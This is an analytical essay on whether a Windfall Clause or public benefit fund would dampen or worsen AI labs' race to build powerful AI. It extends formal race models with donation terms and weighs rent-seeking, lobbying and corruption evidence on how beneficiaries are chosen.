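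In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which would begin with 5% of the company's shares and could receive another 2%, at the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund resembles a Windfall Clause in that a more successful company can give away a larger part of itself, but it is not one, because it holds shares and does not depend on profits reaching a threshold. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a company that might make large gifts to non-profits or pay "specific populations" directly, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not yet said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

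This is close to what Larks predicted, with a company setting up its own distributor and leaving the beneficiaries open. But Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which addresses Larks's concern about politics. That restriction should lower *v* for an executive who mainly cares about elections, but it would change *v* little for one who cares about, say, medical research or the future of work.

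West's suggestion to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings works better in this respect. An executive with a share *a* of the company would direct only that share of the donations, so the prize would be (1 − *t*)*a* + *tav*. This exceeds *a* only if *v* is above 1. If *v* were 0.5, the prize for West's founder would fall from 10% to 7.5%. If *v* were 1, the prize would not change, which is Larks's point that the clause makes no difference to shareholders who already give to charity. West was not sure that venture capitalists would spend the money better than chief executives.

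### What the loser gets

The race incentive is the gain from finishing first rather than second, so it depends on how the clause affects the loser as well as on the size of the prize.

Larks says losers of the race would miss part of the return on their ordinary investments. A commenter doubted that small shareholdings could matter to anyone's influence over the future. Larks replied that the shareholders who matter here are rival chief executives, who are probably rich and heavily invested in the stock market. Inequality even helps here, because it gives the people who decide how fast to go a larger stake in each other's success.

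I find this part of the argument weak for individuals. A rival with $1 billion invested in a company worth $2 trillion owns 0.05% of it. If the company donates half of its profits, the rival loses 0.025% of them, which is far less than the change in the winner's prize. The effect can be much larger for firms. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns 13.4% of it, and Amazon owns 14.6%, according to Zinner. Google's Anthropic shares carry no general vote but have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares. If Anthropic won and donated half of its profits, Google's claim would fall from 13.4% of the total to 6.7%, making losing noticeably worse for Google. How much Google's executives would care depends on their own holdings in Google.

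Rivals' dislike of each other's causes probably matters more. Many technology executives are politically active, and Larks points out that they often disagree. They could be frightened of losing to a political enemy with trillions of dollars to spend, but only disappointed to lose to a company whose profits go to millions of unconnected investors.

Management discretion could also weaken the incentive to race. An executive who thinks malaria nets are a better use of money than dividends should be pleased when a rival donates, even if the rival chooses the charity. Two generous executives with similar tastes would then have less reason to race each other.

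The next table shows how these possibilities combine, again as percentages of the winner's profits. Two rival founders each own 10% of their own firm and none of the other's. Either firm would donate half of its profits, and each founder values a dollar for a favoured cause at 50 cents.

| Arrangement | Value of winning | Value of losing | Race incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 10 | 0 | 10 |
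| Winner chooses, and the loser is indifferent to the causes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Winner chooses, and each donated dollar is as bad for the loser as losing 20 cents | 30 | −10 | 40 |
| Each firm fixes its founder's favourite cause in advance, and the loser is indifferent | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both firms fix the same cause in advance, and both founders favour it | 30 | 25 | 5 |

### One beneficiary for every firm

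The last two rows show why Larks's remedy of fixing the beneficiaries in advance works only if all firms choose the same ones. When both firms support the same cause, winning is worth as much to a founder as it was under management discretion, but losing is worth almost as much as winning because the cause gets its money either way. The founder gains only a tenth of the undonated half by winning.

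The rivals do not have to like the beneficiary or agree about its merits, as long as the same amount goes to the same place whoever wins. Even if one founder thinks that equal payments to everyone are wonderful and the other thinks they are a waste, neither can change the payments by winning. Every firm with a serious chance of winning therefore has to commit to similar terms. If one of them stays out, a founder who cares about the common beneficiary has a reason to beat that firm.

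Fixing the beneficiaries in advance does not make winning the race less attractive if each firm picks a different cause. A founder who has named a cause in the contract has as much reason to win for its sake as one who plans to name it later, and a rival who hates the cause has as much reason to stop that founder from winning. Naming causes early may even make the rivalry worse, because each side can see exactly what the other would fund.

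A firm acting alone can still reduce its own incentive to race by picking a beneficiary that its executives have no special interest in. If one founder does this while the other keeps discretion, the first founder's race incentive is 15, compared with 40 if both keep discretion. This assumes that the first founder dislikes the other's causes as much as in the table. But the first founder has to give up a lot of influence, while the rival gives up nothing.

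For executives who own few shares, a common beneficiary mainly prevents the clause from doing harm. The hired executive with 0.5% of the shares has a race incentive of 0.5 without a clause and 0.25 with a common beneficiary, and neither is likely to matter much compared with ambition or fear of what a rival might build. Musk's incentive falls from 48.4 to 24.2, which gives him a real financial reason to slow down if money drives him.

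In 2026, Anthropic left the recipients of its fund open, while Musk promised to give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" the following year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Musk's promise names its beneficiaries, but under either commitment, the recipients gain when the company that made it beats the other.

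## A race model with fixed and discretionary beneficiaries

The race incentive measures what a firm or its chief executive gains by finishing first, but not how much safety they would give up for that gain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), and Bova and colleagues added a Windfall Clause to it in 2021. With one more change, the model can be used to compare a beneficiary that all firms share with one that the winner chooses.

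### Capability minus safety

Several firms compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would ruin every firm, however careful the losers were. If the winner's level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

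A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The maximum μ reflects how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, one firm is usually far ahead, and skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

A firm's enmity depends on how much it fears disaster as well as how much it dislikes its rival. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a firm, losing 0 and disaster −1. Losing is halfway between the best outcome and the worst, so enmity is 0.5. If disaster is worth −9 instead, enmity is only 0.1, even though the firm dislikes its rival just as much. A firm that expects an AI disaster to kill everyone should therefore have low enmity, unless it thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad.

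### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose all the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. The runner-up can still win by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up's has to be just below *s* − Δ, so winning this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader if

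*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can afford a safety of Δ/*e* and no more, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the runner-up could win by choosing a safety just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth just under 0.5 to the runner-up, compared with 0.4 for losing. If the leader chooses 0.6, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the runner-up, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The leader wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster. Both firms would prefer the leader to win with complete safety, which would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up.

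The runner-up's temptation has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which the model leaves out because its firms choose only once.

The race can be safer when firms know less about each other's capability and their own. With two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 23% if both firms' capabilities are public, 19% if each firm knows only its own, and zero if neither firm knows either capability. A firm that cannot tell whether its rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, but Armstrong and colleagues found complete ignorance safest throughout.

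### Adding a donation

Bova and colleagues let the winner donate a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, written *d* here, is the same for all firms. At 0, a donated dollar is as good as one the winning firm keeps for itself, and at 1 the donation is as bad as disaster. Before multiplying by the winner's safety, the payoffs are

winner: 1 − τ*d*

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*).

The causes receive the same money whoever wins, so the donation is worth τ(1 − *d*) to each firm. The firms race only for the part the winner keeps. The runner-up's decision is the same as before, except that an effective enmity of *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*) replaces *e*. If firms pledge the whole prize, effective enmity falls to zero and the leader takes every precaution.

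A firm can still gain from giving away the entire prize, even if it thinks the money will be spent rather badly, because doing so can prevent a disaster. With two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the winner's safety averages 0.77 without a clause, so the chance of disaster is 23%. A firm that does not yet know its capability expects to win half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.77 times the average of 1 and 0.5, or about 0.58. If both firms pledge everything, there is never a disaster and each gets 1 − *d* whoever wins. Pledging everything is therefore rational as long as *d* is no higher than 0.42, which Bova and colleagues round to 0.4.

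The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. The figures below follow from their formula, and each row changes one feature of the example.

| Race | Average chance of disaster without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which pledging everything is rational |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 |
| Three firms | 32% | 0.54 |
| Five firms | 45% | 0.67 |
| μ = 1 | 42% | 0.56 |
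| *e* = 1 | 42% | 0.71 |

With three or more firms, the limit is higher than enmity, so each firm would rather pledge everything, even to a cause it likes less than a rival's victory, than take its chances in the race. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making the race more dangerous to get firms to sign. If the negotiations then failed, everyone would still face the added danger.

These calculations assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. Firms need not fear being the only one to give money away, because each is choosing between a clause for everyone and no clause.

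### After the firms learn who is ahead

A promise may look good to a firm that knows nothing about its position in the race, but worse once the firm is winning. Bova and colleagues compare an early clause, signed before any leader emerges, with a late one, signed when every firm's capabilities are public. They conclude that firms rarely want to back out.

Their reasoning works well for a close race. In the example with a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety without a clause is 0.6. If donation enmity is 0.2, a pledge of 45% is enough to make complete safety possible, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91. More generally, if the leader's safety without a clause is *s*, some clause makes both firms better off as long as donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + *s*), which is always at least 0.5.

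"Rarely" is too strong, though. A leader whose margin is at least as large as its enmity can already choose complete safety, so a clause costs it money and gains it nothing. With two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, about 56% of leaders are in this position. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a leader does not gain, but when they average the limit for late clauses, they count it as willing to accept a donation enmity of 0.5. That gives an average of 0.59, well above the early limit of 0.42. If these leaders count as zero, the average falls to 0.31, below the early limit.

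Suppose both firms have pledged everything early on and donation enmity is 0.2. The leader gets 0.8 if it keeps the pledge. It would do better without a clause whenever its safety would then exceed 0.8, which happens in 64% of cases. The runner-up always wants the clause to continue, because losing without one is never worth more than 0.5.

But the leaders with the most to gain from leaving the clause are so far ahead that, without it, the chance of disaster would be below 20% and often zero. If they left, the beneficiaries would bear most of the loss. So even a clause that firms gladly keep in a close race may need legal enforcement if the beneficiaries are to get any money when one firm is far ahead.

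### When winner and loser disagree about the causes

A single donation enmity for all firms suits a common beneficiary that they all like equally, but not management discretion, because the winner picks causes it likes and the loser may detest them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams. The following extension, which appears in neither paper, applies the same idea to donations.

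Let *d*(winner) be the winner's donation enmity towards the causes that receive its money, and *d*(loser) the loser's enmity towards those same causes. The payoffs, again before multiplying by the winner's safety, are

*W* = 1 − τ*d*(winner)

*L* = (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*(loser)).

If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can win by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *W*(*s* − Δ), or lose and get *Ls*. It undercuts the leader when *s* is greater than Δ/(1 − *L*/*W*). Effective enmity is therefore 1 − *L*/*W*, and the winner's safety is Δ divided by that number, up to a maximum of 1.

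In the table, enmity is 0.5, firms pledge half of the prize and the leader's margin is 0.3. The last column instead gives the average chance of disaster over all margins, for two firms and μ = 2.

| Arrangement | *d*(winner) | *d*(loser) | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | – | – | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 23% |
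| Common beneficiary, both dislike it mildly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 13% |
| Common beneficiary, both dislike it strongly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 19% |
| Discretion, loser dislikes the causes mildly | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 16% |
| Discretion, loser dislikes them as much as the rival's victory | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 23% |
| Discretion, loser dislikes them strongly | 0 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 29% |

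Management discretion can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the winner is entirely happy with its own choice, effective enmity is (1 − τ)*e* + τ*d*(loser), a weighted average of the loser's feelings about the winner's profits and causes. A discretionary clause therefore increases the danger only if the loser would rather the winner kept the money than gave it to those causes. Executives with opposing politics may meet this condition, but those with similar tastes do not.

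A common beneficiary reduces effective enmity even if the firms dislike it. If both strongly dislike it, the winner's safety rises from 0.60 to 0.72, but the winner's payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.43 and the loser's from 0.30 to 0.25, so neither would sign the clause. If each firm names its own favourite cause in advance, safety and payoffs are the same as under discretion. In this model, a clause therefore needs a shared beneficiary that the firms do not strongly dislike.

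The runner-up's decision determines how safe the leader can be and still win, so a beneficiary makes the race safer mainly by appealing to whichever firm is behind. The leader's opinion of the beneficiary determines whether it will sign the agreement, or stay in it once it knows it is ahead. Nobody knows in advance which firm will lead, so the beneficiary has to be tolerable to all of them.

Firms that understood all this would also reject a discretionary clause if they hated each other's causes. With the clause, the winner gets 0.46 instead of 0.60 and the loser gets 0.16 instead of 0.30. The danger is greater if firms sign separately, for goodwill or to attract staff, without thinking about what a rival would do with the money.

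But a donation enmity of 0.8 is extreme. If a firm cares nothing about a cause, giving money to it is no worse than burning it. To reach 0.8, a firm that equates disaster with human extinction would have to consider the donations almost as bad as extinction. Suppose fear of disaster reduces every enmity to a fifth of its value in the table, so that *e* is 0.1 and the loser's donation enmity is 0.16. Discretion still increases effective enmity, from 0.10 to 0.13, but the leader can be completely safe whenever its margin is at least 0.13. The choice of beneficiary then affects safety only in a very close race.

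### What the model leaves out

The model treats each firm as a single actor and does not let donation enmity fall below zero. It therefore leaves out chief executives who would rather direct a donated dollar than let shareholders keep it, so the table probably understates the danger of discretion at firms whose executives own few shares.

In the model, disaster is also equally bad for everyone. If the runner-up has less to lose than the leader, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy, its enmity is higher and the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead. The choice of beneficiary can partly offset this, but only if the runner-up cares where the money goes.

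Requiring every firm to join may be stricter than necessary. If the leader alone pledges half of the prize to the mildly disliked beneficiary, its safety is 0.86, compared with 0.60 without a clause, and its own payoff rises to 0.77. The runner-up is less afraid of losing, so the leader can be more careful. But this works only if the leader knows its position, and the main argument for signing early is that no firm knows its position yet.

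Economists who have modelled one-sided restraint disagree about how much it achieves. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors make the race more dangerous. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. In its model of three AI developers, one slows almost to a halt and the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. This achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that would follow if all three slowed as much as the first.

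### Newer models with shared prizes

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes closest to modelling a Windfall Clause in a different kind of race. Two rivals, which Tan mostly imagines as the US and China, choose when to deploy an AI system. More time for research makes it more likely to be safe. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and gets a share 1 − *S* of the system's value *V*, while the other gets *S*. A disaster costs each of them *D*. If *p* is the chance that the system is safe, the expected payoffs are

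leader: *p*(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower: *pSV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Each rival is willing to deploy first once *V* exceeds *I*/(*p*(1 − 2*S*)), however severe the disaster would be.

Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 10 and *p* is 0.8. If the winner takes everything, the rivals deploy once the system is worth 1.25, even though the leader should expect a loss until it is worth 3.75, and the two together should expect a loss until it is worth 6.25. Tan calls the range of values in which a rival deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region".

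Tan treats the Windfall Clause as an increase in *S*. In this example, a share of 0.4 for the follower raises the deployment threshold to 6.25, the best level for the two together. An equal split removes any reason to deploy first. The share needed is (1 − *p*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*), which approaches one half as the disaster gets worse. Since nobody knows *p* or *D*, Tan suggests erring on the side of sharing too much.

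The money in this version goes to the rival, whereas the 2020 proposal sends it to outside beneficiaries. If the winner donates a share τ to a beneficiary that both rivals value equally, Tan's equations give a deployment threshold of *I*/(*p*(1 − τ)). The winner has to donate 80% of the value to have the same effect as paying the rival 40%, because a donation only reduces what the winner keeps, while a payment to the rival also makes following more attractive. However, payments between competing companies could violate antitrust law, a problem Larks raised about sharing profits among AI firms' investors. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to private deals between pairs of developers, who agree in advance how to share intellectual property and the gains from joint work.

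In Tan's model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, the threshold is the same however much firms dislike the common beneficiary, because Tan assumes a disaster is equally likely whoever deploys. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the runner-up can win only by being less safe than the leader, so it must weigh the extra danger against what winning is worth. This setup seems more realistic for a firm that is behind and tempted to skip tests. Tan's assumption fits two equally advanced rivals both ready to deploy.

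Tan also considers rivals who each believe that their own system is safer. This gives each a reason to go first, which is stronger the more harmful a disaster would be. Sharing the prize equally would not remove this motive, because it comes from distrust of the other's engineering, which no choice of beneficiary can do much to reduce.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two countries face a simpler choice, to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so this advantage plays the same role as enmity. Reducing it makes a stable mutual pause possible in more circumstances. By that logic, a fund that paid people in both countries would help more than one that paid only Americans, because only the shared fund would give the losing country part of the gains.

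In Gan's main scenario, half of the industry's eventual value goes to whichever of the three developers wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If only a quarter goes to the winner alone, each developer cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If speed has no effect on who gets that value, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

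Gan does not model donations, but the equations show that the recipient matters here too. Dividing half of the winner's prize equally among the three developers would reduce the winner-only share from a half to a quarter. The same reduction would require two thirds of the prize if the money went to a cause that none of them valued, but only one third if all three valued the cause as much as their own profits. In that case, every donated dollar would count in full for each of them.

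Sharing the prize may be unnecessary if firms can watch each other and respond, because self-interest alone may keep them at a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that the model of Armstrong and colleagues has firms make a single, permanent choice. In their own model, two firms that share no profits can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

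Openness also has the opposite effect in this setting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability increases the danger because the runner-up can tell when undercutting will work. In Fudenberg and Koh's, secrecy increases it because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival has time to react. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms might also hold back to learn from the mistakes of a rival that deploys first. They also find that competition can still lead to premature deployment when waiting would maximize the firms' joint profits, and a shared prize is most useful under those conditions.

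## Rent-seeking before and after the beneficiaries are chosen

Charities, governments, universities and political movements would all like to receive the money donated from an AI windfall. Until someone settles who gets it, each has a reason to spend money persuading whoever decides. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending effort or money to capture existing wealth rather than to create more. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks suggested that fixing the beneficiaries in advance "potentially reduces rent seeking in the future", but did not say why. The theory of contests offers a reason, though it is weaker than it first looks.

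### What an unassigned fortune attracts

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that theft makes a society poorer, even though it only moves money from one person to another. Many would-be thieves spend time and money on preparations, and most of them get nothing. Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, explain that the same kind of waste occurs when companies lobby for a monopoly or a tariff.

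Tullock later modelled such a contest as a lottery. Each of *n* claimants spends as much as it likes on persuasion, nobody gets a refund, and a claimant's chance of winning the prize *V* equals its share of the total spending. An extra dollar raises a claimant's expected winnings by *V* times the others' spending, divided by the square of everyone's spending. The claimant stops when that gain has fallen to one dollar. If all claimants are alike and each spends *x*, they stop when

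(*n* − 1)*xV*/(*nx*)² = 1,

so each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². Together, as Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, shows, they spend

(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

In the 2020 proposal's example, a successful firm owes $488 billion a year. The table shows what would happen if equal claimants competed for one year's payment.

| Claimants | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain for each, after its spending |
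|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $122 billion | $244 billion | $122 billion |
| 5 | $78 billion | $390 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 | $44 billion | $439 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 100 | $4.8 billion | $483 billion | $49 million |

With ten claimants, the winner still receives $488 billion, but the claimants as a group are only $49 billion better off. If the biggest spender always wins instead, even two equal claimants together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

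These figures are better read as upper limits than as forecasts. Ten charities could not each raise $44 billion, which is more than twice what all American companies gave to charity in 2014. Governments could, but Tullock noticed that people spend much less on rent-seeking than his model predicts. Hillman and Long report his two explanations. One is that politicians in democracies have to disguise the favours they hand out, which makes favours harder to grant. The other is that lobbyists often want something that benefits a whole group, such as a new road, so each member leaves the lobbying to the others.

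Neither explanation is very reassuring about a chief executive with a huge donation budget, because the executive has no need to disguise a gift to a charity and the charity does not have to share it with its rivals. Hillman and Long add that rent-seeking is easier in autocracies, where only the ruler or someone close to the ruler needs persuading, than in democracies, where lobbyists must win over committees. Management discretion resembles an autocracy in this respect, while a panel of independent grant-makers resembles a committee.

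An executive with known favourites might attract less lobbying than an open-minded one. In a version of the contest with two claimants, Corchón gives each a prior chance of winning and finds that their total spending is twice the product of those chances, multiplied by the prize. They spend $244 billion if they start level, but only $88 billion if one starts with a 90% chance, perhaps because the executive sits on its board, and that claimant still wins nine times out of ten. The amount spent on lobbying is therefore a poor measure of how well the windfall is used, since claimants spend little when the donor has already decided who should get it.

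Some of the spending may also be useful. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing, such as a fight over a monopoly, from those that reward something valuable, such as research. Charities that competed for a windfall by running careful trials of their programmes would produce useful evidence even if they lost, unlike charities that competed by dining with the executive's friends.

### Why settling early might cost less

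The prize is much smaller before a firm has earned the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected present value of the same promise at $649 million in 2019, for a firm with a 1% chance of earning the windfall by 2060. Ten claimants competing for that amount would spend $584 million. If they waited until 2060 and competed once for the whole stream of payments, the prize would be about $4.9 trillion, discounted the same way, and they would spend about $4.4 trillion.

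This comparison overstates the advantage of fixing the beneficiaries early. The late fight happens only if the firm succeeds, and 41 years later. After a 99% reduction for the chance of failure and the same discounting, the $4.4 trillion spent on it is worth $584 million in 2019, the same as the early fight. The two are equal because claimants in Tullock's contest always spend the same fraction of what the prize is worth to them at the time. Fixing the beneficiaries early means that claimants are certain to waste a little, usually over a windfall that never comes, instead of having a small chance of wasting an enormous amount.

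Fixing the beneficiaries early therefore has to save money in some other way. It may do so because society should care more about the distant future than the claimants do. O'Keefe and colleagues discount the firm's payments at 10% a year, but argue that this rate is inappropriate for many of the Clause's public benefits. If claimants discount at 10% and society at 3%, the late fight would be expected to cost society about $13 billion, more than twenty times as much as the early one.

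Small prizes also attract fewer claimants. In Corchón's model, people can either enter a contest for a prize *V* or do productive work that would earn each of them *ρ*, and they keep entering until there are √(*V*/*ρ*) claimants. Suppose a serious campaign means giving up $100 million of other earnings. The early prize would then attract two or three claimants, who would together spend between half and two thirds of its value. The late prize would attract about 220, who would spend nearly all of its value. If a campaign meant giving up $1 billion, nobody would enter the early contest.

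O'Keefe and colleagues argue for bargaining early, while conditions are still "calm", on grounds that do not depend on these calculations. They foresee that, without an agreement, the public would press for taxes or seizure and the firm would use its wealth to resist. They expect this "largely zero-sum fight" to waste resources, though they do not predict who would win. An early Clause could spare both sides that waste even if neither got everything it wanted.

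Early bargaining is calm mainly because the money is remote. Uncertainty about the future may also make people more even-handed, but universities, churches and development agencies already know which rules would favour them. India likewise knows that it would do better from equal shares per person than from equal shares per country.

The windfall may not stay remote for long. If it were ten years away instead of 41, and the firm's chance of earning it were 10% instead of 1%, the same promise would be worth about $170 billion, and ten claimants would spend $153 billion competing for it. Choosing a common beneficiary for all firms would do the most to weaken their incentive to race, but it would also raise the stakes, because a single negotiation would decide where the money goes whichever signatory earns it. Firms that want to negotiate with little lobbying have to do so while hardly anyone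 believes the windfall will happen.

### How the fight moves and returns

If the beneficiaries are fixed in advance, someone still has to write the names or the formula into the contract, and lobbyists will then concentrate on the people drafting it. Hillman and Long describe two-stage contests in which claimants first lobby for a policy that creates a privilege and then compete to receive it. A firm that announced it was choosing its permanent beneficiaries next spring would attract the same kind of lobbying as a firm with a grant budget, and the amount would depend on how seriously people took the promise.

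The contest can also resume after the beneficiaries are fixed. Hillman and Long note that winners may have to defend their gains later, or may lose them when policy changes. Suppose everyone expects a 50% chance that the terms will be reopened when the profits arrive. A place in the contract is then worth half as much, so ten claimants spend $292 million to get one instead of $584 million. But if the terms are reopened, the late contest is as large as if the beneficiaries had never been fixed. Claimants who wrongly believe that the early terms are final waste even more, because they pay for a full contest twice.

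Even when a formula clearly names the recipients, they can still gain by changing the law or the figures the formula uses, as happened in Brazil. The federal government there shares part of its tax revenue among municipalities according to population, with a higher payment for each larger size bracket. During the 1990s some municipalities split, which left the original ones with fewer people and should have reduced their payments. Instead, several changes to the law froze the old payments, and the government allowed until 2008 for the transition to the correct amounts. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, add that officials may have manipulated some of the population figures near the thresholds, where a few extra residents meant a larger payment.

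If someone tried to reopen the terms, how strongly a fixed group of beneficiaries defended its share may depend on the group's size. Corchón describes a contest between two groups whose members decide individually how much to contribute. If the winners divide a cash prize among themselves and each additional unit of effort costs the same, a group's total effort is inversely proportional to its size. A group of a thousand would outspend a group of a million by a thousand to one, because each of its members stands to gain a thousand times as much.

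This puts equal payments to everyone at a disadvantage. Divided among eight billion people, $488 billion is $61 each, which is too little for most people to lobby over. A few hundred contractors who wanted the money for an infrastructure programme would each have much more at stake. In the model, the disadvantage disappears if the benefit does not have to be divided, as with eradicating a disease. It would also matter less if the large group had an organisation that could make its members contribute, or if nobody had the power to amend the terms.

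### What happened to other open windfalls

Economists have mostly studied windfalls to governments, where an increase in oil prices or grants suddenly gives politicians more to spend. Tornell and Lane (1994), in *Are Windfalls a Curse?*, noted that several countries borrowed more from abroad, or lent less, after a temporary rise in their export prices, although they could have saved the extra income. Many of these countries grew no faster after the boom. Tornell and Lane argued that the result depended on how a country controlled its public spending.

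Lane and Tornell's later model, in *The Voracity Effect* (1999), describes a country with weak legal and political institutions and several powerful groups that can each draw on the same pool of wealth through the public budget. A group has little reason to leave money in the pool if another group will take it. A windfall can therefore increase redistribution more than proportionally and slow economic growth, which Lane and Tornell call the voracity effect. In the model, growth is faster when power is less concentrated.

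The model only partly resembles a firm's donations. Its groups can draw on the whole economy's capital, while a Windfall Clause caps the donation at a share of profits, so claimants could take more only by getting the cap raised. The model also applies badly to a chief executive who decides alone, because no one else can draw on the money. It fits a distributor with several powerful factions better. In the AI for Good Fund, for example, a unit that left money unspent might see another unit receive it.

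The Brazilian payments provide better evidence of cause and effect. A town with slightly more than 10,189 people receives more than a similar town with slightly fewer, and payments jump again at larger population sizes. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) used these jumps in *The Political Resource Curse* to study how extra money affected local politics under mayors who served between 2001 and 2008. They measured corruption with reports from federal auditors, who chose municipalities by public lottery and looked for fraud, inflated invoices and contracts awarded without competition.

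In the earlier version of their study, Brollo and colleagues found that when transfers were 10% larger, a broad measure of corruption rose by 4.7 percentage points and a measure limited to severe violations rose by 7.3 points, or about 16% of its average. The share of rival candidates with a college degree fell by 2.7 points, and the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points. Voters judge a mayor partly by local services, so a larger budget lets the mayor steal more without services visibly declining. The evidence also suggests that voters punished known corruption less where transfers were larger.

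A mayor with extra federal money is in some ways like an executive with a donation budget. Both spend money that the people supervising them did not contribute directly, and the more money there is, the harder abuse is to notice. But the study measures corruption, not lobbying, and a company donating to charity faces auditors and shareholders instead of voters. The mayors also lacked complete freedom, since they had to spend 15% of the money on education and another 15% on health. The results do not show whether they stole less from those parts. Larger transfers also did some good, increasing spending on schools and improving literacy in an earlier study that Brollo and colleagues mention.

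### Donations as a way of lobbying

Corporate giving is the closest comparison, and here the firm does the rent-seeking. A company that chooses where to donate can pick charities that matter to politicians. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) looked for this in grants made between 1998 and 2014 by 324 foundations linked to large American companies.

Bertrand and colleagues followed each company and congressional district over time, because a company and a politician might simply like the same charities. When a district's representative joined a committee that handled issues the company was lobbying on, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the district. Donations from companies' political action committees, which fund election campaigns, followed the same pattern. When a representative left Congress, both kinds of giving to the district fell and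 later recovered. A charity with a politician on its board was also more than four times as likely to receive a grant as a similar charity without one.

To estimate how much of the charitable giving was political, Bertrand and colleagues compared how strongly charitable and campaign giving responded to committee seats. Charitable giving responded 6.3% as strongly. If campaign giving is entirely political and a committee seat raises the value of both kinds of donation equally, about 6.3% of charitable giving is political too. That share of all corporate charitable giving in 2014 would be $1.13 billion, two and a half times what political action committees gave to candidates during the two-year election cycle. If a committee seat instead raises the value of a campaign donation by twice as much as that of a charitable one, the political share doubles to 12.6%.

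If a firm donated $488 billion a year and 6.3% of that went toward political influence, it would spend about $31 billion on influence, nearly ten times what all companies and groups spent on federal lobbying in 2014. This is a rough illustration, because nobody knows whether the share would stay the same at that scale. It might fall if only a limited number of charities matter to politicians, or rise because a firm earning a noticeable share of world output would have much to fear from regulators.

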